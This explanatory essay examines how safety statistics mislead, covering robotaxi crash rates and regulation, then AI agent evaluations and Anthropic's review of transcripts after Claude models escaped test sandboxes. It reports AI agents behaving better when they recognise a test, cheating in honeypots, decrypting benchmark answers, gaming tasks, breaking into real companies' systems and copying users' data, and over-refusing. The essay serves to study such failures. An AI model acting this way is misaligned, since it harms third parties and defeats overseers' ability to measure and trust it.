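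Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost the distance in the formula. In its September 2026 update, which covered 271 million miles, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

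These percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. If the 841 injury crashes avoided are 82% of the expected total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. For serious crashes, Waymo's safety page gave a reduction of 94%, or 47 crashes, over the 220 million miles to March 2026. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but the small number of actual crashes makes the exact reduction uncertain. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99%.

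At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. A fleet with the same death rate would have one or none about 20% of the time. Waymo also lacks the record without deaths that the 275-million-mile test requires. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and somebody died. Waymo's headline comparison combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, which provides enough events to count but leaves open whether its death rate is lower than human drivers'.

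### Choosing the comparison

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it reports to the regulator by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. It compares this rate with human crash rates in the same areas on roads other than motorways. Waymo's count includes crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) notes. Waymo (2025) also publishes its data files and a log of every change in method, so other researchers can check the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorts the crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into eleven types.

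The human benchmark still involves judgement. Many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and these need less correction for underreporting.

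Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with a smaller number. An insurance-industry study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered roughly 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the exception, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Austin accounts for only 7% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, so even a bad record there would barely affect the fleet's average.

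Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins reported in The Verge. Waymo does publish its mileage, but according to IIHS, other driverless companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

Tesla's figures show how a crash rate can mislead. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, and a US average of one per roughly 700,000 miles. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where everyone crashes less per mile. Suppose that Autopilot and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million elsewhere. If Autopilot does 90% of its miles on motorways and humans do 30%, Autopilot would crash once every 3.1 million miles and humans once every 1.3 million, so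 Autopilot would look more than twice as safe even though it is no safer on either type of road.

The two figures also cover different sets of crashes. Tesla mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national average drew on crashes reported to police. In 2024 the federal regulator found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

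Tesla has addressed some of these problems. It counts a crash against the system if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the crash still counts if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. In late 2025 it also began publishing separate figures for motorways and other roads for its more advanced system, in which the system still had a much lower crash rate than human drivers. Adjustments like these don't show who was in control, though. If an attentive driver brakes in time to prevent a crash that the software was about to cause, the statistics still count that mile as a safe one for the software.

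California required companies testing cars with a human safety driver to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement about every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019. The 2019 figure put it ahead of Waymo, which had one every 13,219 miles, but Baidu's figure was based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. Readers could not tell from the rankings whether Baidu had improved a great deal, chosen easier roads, or given its drivers different instructions.

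Waymo said in 2020 that the disengagement rate gave no useful insight into what its cars could do. Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, argued that many disengagements were simply cautious. Both had an interest in saying so, but they were right. The easiest way for a company to improve its rate is to tell its drivers to intervene less, which makes testing more dangerous. The reports also described each disengagement, and those descriptions were more useful than the rate.

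### A report for every crash

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, took a different approach by issuing a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report individual crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the current rules, which require a company to report a crash if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the consequences were serious enough. The order covers both driverless systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, but companies must report more kinds of crash for driverless systems.

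NHTSA has amended the order several times, and the main changes have concerned speed and scope.

| Version in force from | What companies must do |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Report serious crashes within a day and update the report after ten days; report other driverless crashes monthly |
| May 2023 | Report some less serious crashes within five days, using a revised definition of when a system counts as "engaged" |
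| June 2025 | Report the most severe crashes within five days and others monthly; leave out driverless crashes with only minor property damage |

The 2025 version also ended most duplicate reports and the monthly reports from companies with nothing new to disclose. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that the car needed towing, a change Consumer Reports criticised. The Verge expected the changes to affect Tesla more than any other company. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports. It expected about 9,574 reports a year from 110 companies, with each report taking about two hours, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). The total cost is about $2.4 million a year, far less than that of the stock market's audit trail.

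The public can download each crash report, which lists the vehicle, the month, the road conditions and what the car hit. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as business secrets: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. These fields would best explain what went wrong. Without the narrative, an outsider can do little with a report except add it to a crash count. In 2025, NHTSA withheld the narratives of Tesla's driverless-taxi crashes in Austin at the company's request.

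NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. It warns readers not to treat crash counts as rates, and that companies with better recording equipment may report more crashes simply because they learn of more. A carmaker that relies on customer complaints to learn of crashes can look safer than one whose cars report every airbag deployment automatically, which gives companies an incentive to record less.

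Marsh (2026), head of the company Robo Shepherd, complained in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that "crash" is a loaded term covering many events outside a manufacturer's influence. The complaint is reasonable if people only count the reports, but anyone who reads them can see whether the car was stationary when someone drove into it.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the autumn of 2023. In September it published a comparison, made with university researchers, in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million miles than human ride-hailing drivers.

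On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi's cameras recorded all of this.

Cruise told journalists that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and did not mention the dragging. The next day its staff met city, state and federal officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.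 According to the firm, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but those at the meetings relied on the video to show it and did not point it out. Cruise's first reports under the Standing General Order also omitted the dragging.

The department learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video in mid-October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also paid $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. Losing the permits hurt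 the company far more than these fines. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

In a crash rate, this would count as one injury crash, started by a human driver. Only the recording showed the car's dangerous behaviour after it first stopped. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct that behaviour and estimated that, without the correction, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that had driven 5 million miles would have had a 5% to 40% chance of at least one such collision. Cruise had excellent detailed evidence, but regulators could not search the recordings themselves and relied on the company to describe them honestly.

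### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus but then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which listed one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about 2 million a week, so the agency judged it very likely that other incidents had occurred.

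In 2024, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who ignored the stop arm, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo. The district's police discovered that Waymo cars were illegally passing the buses only when the Atlanta incident led them to review the footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

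In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers described what the footage showed. Waymo's cars had committed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs, and Waymo refused.

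Waymo's safety statistics remained excellent while its cars were illegally passing school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that a spokesperson responded to the videos by saying Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. The reported reduction in serious crashes went from 92% in the update covering 170 million miles to 94% and then 95%. None of these figures could have revealed the violations, because no car had hit anyone at a bus. The violations also didn't have to be reported under the Standing General Order, which covers only crashes.

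Illegal passes can lead to hitting a child, and a few harmless ones don't show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are still consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12% per pass. The footage therefore provided a warning that Waymo's 100 million miles of crash data did not.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also said it was better than human drivers around school buses, which may be true. The district records about 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. If half of those occurred before mid-January, Waymo's 24 violations by then were about 0.7% of the total. Its cars did better than average only if they accounted for more than 0.7% of all encounters with stopped buses. Neither source of data includes that number, because the bus cameras photograph only offenders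 and Waymo's crash rates don't count encounters with buses.

The district had the evidence but could do little more than write tickets, because Texas has banned its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. By early March it had issued 25, and Waymo paid each one on time, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At $300 each, the tickets would have cost the company about $7,500. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". A fault in Waymo's software affects every car that runs it until engineers correct it.

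NHTSA did have power over the whole fleet. On 24 November the head of its defects office asked Waymo whether it would pause service as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update it had finished installing on 17 November. Waymo also brought two cars to a district car park in early December and tested them around seven buses. The district said two or three more violations followed.

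NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a January violation in which a Waymo on an Austin street was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. In a count of violations, this is one more software failure, but the report shows that a human gave the software the wrong answer. Better training for assistants might prevent similar violations even if better bus detection did not.

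On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

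Both statements can be true if the update helped but did not solve the problem. Many more school weeks have passed since the update was completed than had passed in the school year before it, so most incidents could fall after it even if they became rarer. They apparently did become rarer in Austin, where the district counted 19 violations by 20 November and had issued only 25 tickets by early March, so the pace fell from about 1.5 a week to roughly 0.4. Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the whole country because NHTSA's public filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) points out.

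## Test scores and failure rates published for AI agents

Waymo calculates its crash rates from driving in real traffic. Developers of agents that write code, browse the web or manage files usually have no such record when they decide whether to release an agent, so most of the figures they publish before release come from tests. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes correctly. A failure rate is the share of test runs in which it does something harmful, such as deleting files without permission. Some laws already require similar figures, such as the results of bias audits.

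### How testers make a failure rate

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical database agent wants to know how often it deletes data without permission. Testers write 200 scenarios in which deletion is a tempting shortcut, such as when the disk is full and a deadline is urgent. They run the agent five times on each scenario, because it can act differently every time, and collect 1,000 transcripts. They give another AI model, the grader, a written definition of unauthorised deletion and have it check every transcript. The grader marks 40 transcripts as containing unauthorised deletion, and the developer publishes a failure rate of 4%.

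That figure describes the 200 scenarios, not customers' ordinary work, where the temptation may rarely arise. It also depends on how the testers count. If they can rewind a run and try a different approach, one scenario may end in three ways, one of them harmful. That scenario counts as one failure if any harmful ending is enough, a third of a failure if the testers average the endings, and possibly no failure if they count only the last attempt.

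The grader makes mistakes too. Suppose people check a sample of its work and find that it catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones. The testers can correct for this:

true rate = (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 3.8%

Here the correction hardly matters. But if the agent really deleted data in 0.1% of runs, the same grader would mark about 1.1% of them, and nearly all of those marks would be wrong. A published rate for a rare behaviour can therefore come mostly from the grader's errors.

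The last step is to calculate the error bar. For 40 failures in 1,000 independent runs, the usual 95% range is 4% ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or 2.8% to 5.2%. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, though. If each scenario is run five times and the correlation between those runs is 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide only as much information as about 333 independent runs, and the range widens to between 1.9% and 6.1%. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each would avoid most of this loss of precision.

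### Right once or right every time

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question repeatedly.

| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
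|---|---|
| At least one right answer within a family | 100% |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right every time, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The share of answers a model gets wrong does not determine the share of groups of answers that contain an error. Suppose a model gets 3% of its answers wrong and we sort the answers into groups of four. If the errors fill whole groups, 3% of the groups contain an error. If no group has more than one error, 12% do. We need the individual results to know which is the case.

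Which definition to use depends on the job. A model that is sometimes wrong may be acceptable when a person can check its answer and ask again, but not when it runs as an unattended agent. If an agent's task has 50 steps and it gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, it will complete all 50 correctly only 22% of the time. Repeated tries also help an attacker, since a model that complies with a dangerous request 4% of the time has a 15% chance of complying at least once in four independent tries.

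Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong at least once in four tries, so their percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also left out agent tasks so that the results would not depend on tools. The useful finding is the gap between the definitions, which was 80 percentage points for the weakest of the 18 models.

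### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can improve a published score by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose it tests 27 variants of the database agent in 1,000 independent runs each, and every variant has a true failure rate of 4%. By chance alone, the lowest of the 27 measured rates will be about 2.8% on average. Publishing that number would understate the agent's failure rate by 30%, even though the developer ran every test and counted the failures correctly.

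Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many models privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, a developer that tested ten variants and kept the best gained about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

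Some of that gain may be real, since variants differ and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. That choice stops being legitimate when the developer hides the number of tries or releases a different version from the one that earned the score. According to Singh and colleagues, the Arena did not guarantee that the released version matched the scored one. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, they disclosed that Cohere had submitted private variants to measure the effect.

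Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so its scores are not evidence of safety. But the same arithmetic applies to safety tests, and a developer that runs one on its own computers can hide failures even more easily.

### Tests that leak into training

Developers can also train a model on material similar to the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of Arena conversations, then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions also drawn from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

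Training on the questions people really ask is harder to judge than hiding bad scores, because it may well make a better product. The gain is misleading only to the extent that it does not carry over to other questions, and an outsider cannot check this from a single score.

Contamination can also be unintentional. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories that a model may find while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model went further, recognising the test and decrypting its answers. The benchmark would count such an answer as correct. Anthropic investigated and published these cases itself, so this is an honest error by the developer, even though the model did not do the task as intended.

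### Choosing the setup

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue that the scaffold greatly affects both accuracy and cost, yet few published comparisons hold it constant. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found earlier tests of four or more of those models with the same scaffold for only two of the benchmarks. A company can therefore outscore a rival whose model is equally good by using a better scaffold.

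Even a single setting can change the result. Kapoor and colleagues found that making models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases. A developer that assumes more reasoning is better may therefore publish a score that is too low, while one that tries both settings and publishes only the better score is reporting a best-of-two result.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so developers have an incentive to score low rather than high. Kapoor and colleagues note that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes an agent look less capable than it is. A developer hoping for a low score has less reason to look for such a fault. The published score would be the same whether the developer weakened the scaffold on purpose or missed a bug. To tell which happened, an outsider needs the transcripts and a list of every setup the developer tried.

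The score may also come from a model that customers no longer get. Kapoor and colleagues found while building their testing software that some providers substitute a different model under the same name without notice.

### Agents that recognise a test

Drivers in the telematics study had fewer crashes while the insurer's device was in the car. An AI agent may likewise behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell them apart. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), describes an experiment with a honeypot, a test that offers the agent an easy way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable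 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. It covers only one added line in one honeypot, so the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, a developer using this test could report 7% or 34% depending on whether they included that line.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, gave agents long tasks that included a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared their decisions with similar ones in real use of OpenAI's models. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six models succeeding less often in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.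 The gaps between tests and real use were largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

These findings may differ because peralice's added line also told the agent what the benchmark measured. An agent that thinks a scenario tests honesty has a reason to be honest, while one that thinks it is a puzzle about getting past obstacles may play along and ignore a warning it would have respected in real work. The models also differ, so this is only a plausible explanation. Either way, readers can't assume that the published rate always errs in the reassuring direction.

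In these cases, the developer is gaming the results only if it trains an agent to spot tests or knowingly publishes a distorted figure. Outsiders have so far had to trust that it does neither. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research organisation agreed in November 2026 to a six-week pilot in which its staff would work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

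### Known risks and new ones

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) presents the company's fixed tests as a way to measure risks it already knows about. It discusses two weaknesses of such tests: their results may not carry over to real use, and models may recognise that they are being tested. To find other problems, the company monitors its models in training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke misbehaviour.

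Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that none of the existing tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring before restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Anthropic has also said that its pre-release audits gave no warning of conduct it later found in transcripts. But OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, so a fixed test can be a good measure of a failure once someone has observed it.

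### Forecasting failures from test results

Aggregate statistics would be much more useful if a developer could calculate from a small test how often an agent will fail in wide use. Jones and colleagues offer a way to do this for failures that never occurred during testing. Their method extends a line from the ten riskiest test questions.

The method works because a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. By multiplying these, testers can calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase:

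| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance of harm from the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

If p is the probability of harm from the riskiest of n questions, then −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, allows three types of distribution for such extremes, and the method assumes one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The developer can then estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployment by multiplying together each question's chance of producing no harm and subtracting the product from one.

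Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the single riskiest question came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some of the others were far off, and the average error was about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions had an average error of about 250-fold. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

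Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions resemble real ones. In the tests on dangerous substances, they also assumed that people would not adapt their questions after a refusal, though a determined attacker would. The method is even harder to apply to agents, because the harm may depend on a long series of actions rather than one sentence whose probability testers can calculate.

OpenAI researchers have since tried to make the test questions more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader with fixed instructions counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers use the counts to forecast how the new model will behave after release.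 They then check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the released model.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a conventional test built from difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a task. The team predicted it in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and found it in 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and calculated that with a perfect simulation the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

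They had also committed in advance to comparing their forecasts with the simple prediction that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Over all 20 kinds, their method was not more accurate than this prediction. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

The main forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Forecasts for agents may be less accurate, because tools that depend on outside systems are hard to simulate realistically. The team did not expect to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred less often than about 3 times in 100,000. The database agent's one-in-a-million catastrophe is about 30 times rarer. Simulation can greatly improve a developer's estimates of common failures, but the developer would still need a method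 like that of Jones and colleagues to estimate very rare ones.

### Reading the logs of scored runs

Kapoor and colleagues kept the transcripts of their 21,730 benchmark runs and used an AI model to help search those from four of the nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

Some agents found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and data, instead of solving the tasks, so their scores on those runs overstated their ability. In simulated airline bookings, agents paid with the wrong credit card. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that gives up on a booking and one that charges the wrong card both score zero, although a real airline would much prefer the one that gives up.

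The transcripts also revealed mistakes by the testers. One scaffold for the airline benchmark leaked data to the agent, so the researchers threw out its results after paying for the runs. Another benchmark included an instruction not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it too cautiously and refused to answer even when they had found the right information, which made their scores too low.

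Reading transcripts can still lead to the wrong conclusion. When peralice skimmed the few Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the agent's account of its work made the grader seem wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the agent used to describe its solutions differed slightly, but enough to matter, from those in its code.

Kapoor and colleagues could not have read all their logs themselves. Their runs used about 2.5 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), or roughly 115,000 per run, which is about as much text as a novel. They relied on an AI model to choose what to look at, but they have published all the logs, so other researchers can check what it missed.

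## Anthropic's search of 481 million AI transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a site for AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered real organisations' computer systems in six of them. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It found a fourth in August.

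All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model has to find secret information by breaking into a simulated network. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The models also lacked the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

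| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried to give up, then entered a third party's systems | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took a real company for the fictional target of nearly the same name, and copied users' data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
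| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then entered a company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### Evidence that nobody had read

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting its search. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its archive for about three months. Neither of the two victims it reached at first had noticed anything. A regulator that relied on victims to report break-ins, as NHTSA relies on carmakers to report crashes, would probably have received no reports.

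Anthropic had recorded the runs but reviewed few of the transcripts. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Coverage was weakest for tests that outside firms had built.

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent in its July search to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, before METR had started its review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

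The January transcript would have been the most useful one to read early, because the Opus 4.6 version reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model later used. If somebody had read it that month, Irregular could probably have closed the route in time to prevent the later break-in. The model had tried to end the task because it could no longer reach its target, but a fault in the testing software kept the run going, and it tried to quit seven more times. A crude screen for repeated attempts to quit would have flagged the transcript.

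After finding this case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job. An automatic filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

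This is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked a large number of similar break-ins, but it is weaker evidence that there were no others. If the four known incidents were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Claude was also reviewing Claude's transcripts, and models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

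The first stage would also miss an agent that did harm without going online, and the result could leave out less serious cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found that models had used several misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. A count of break-ins excludes precursors like these.

### One in 23,500 or one in 69 million

The two searches give very different failure rates. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, even though it includes one more break-in.

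The higher figure is the share of runs in which Claude entered a real organisation's systems, among the cybersecurity test runs that Anthropic believed in July might have had internet access. It leaves out the January run and the set of transcripts that contained it. Four of the six runs repeated one exercise and made the same mistake about the same company, so the six were not independent. Counting incidents rather than runs gives 3 in 141,006, or 1 in 47,000.

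The lower figure is the share of all transcripts in the wider search. Many of those transcripts gave Claude no reason or opportunity to break into anything, and one job can produce several transcripts if the agent starts subagents. Anthropic gave the 481 million figure to show how widely it had searched, not as the basis for a failure rate. But a developer who wanted a reassuring rate could divide by the total number of transcripts, and could lower the rate further by adding more harmless ones.

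Neither figure predicts how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. Customers rarely ask it to attack a computer network, and the released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. On the other hand, the tests ran in environments that were supposed to be sealed, whereas many customers deliberately give their agents internet access. A forecast would need two other numbers:

rate in ordinary use = how often the dangerous conditions arise × how often the agent does harm when they do

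### Recreating the conditions

Anthropic has measured something like the second of these numbers. It built capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and had an AI auditor simulate the surrounding world. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic reports 150 runs, so the margin of error is about six percentage points if the runs were independent. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took at least one such action in 31% and 33% of runs.

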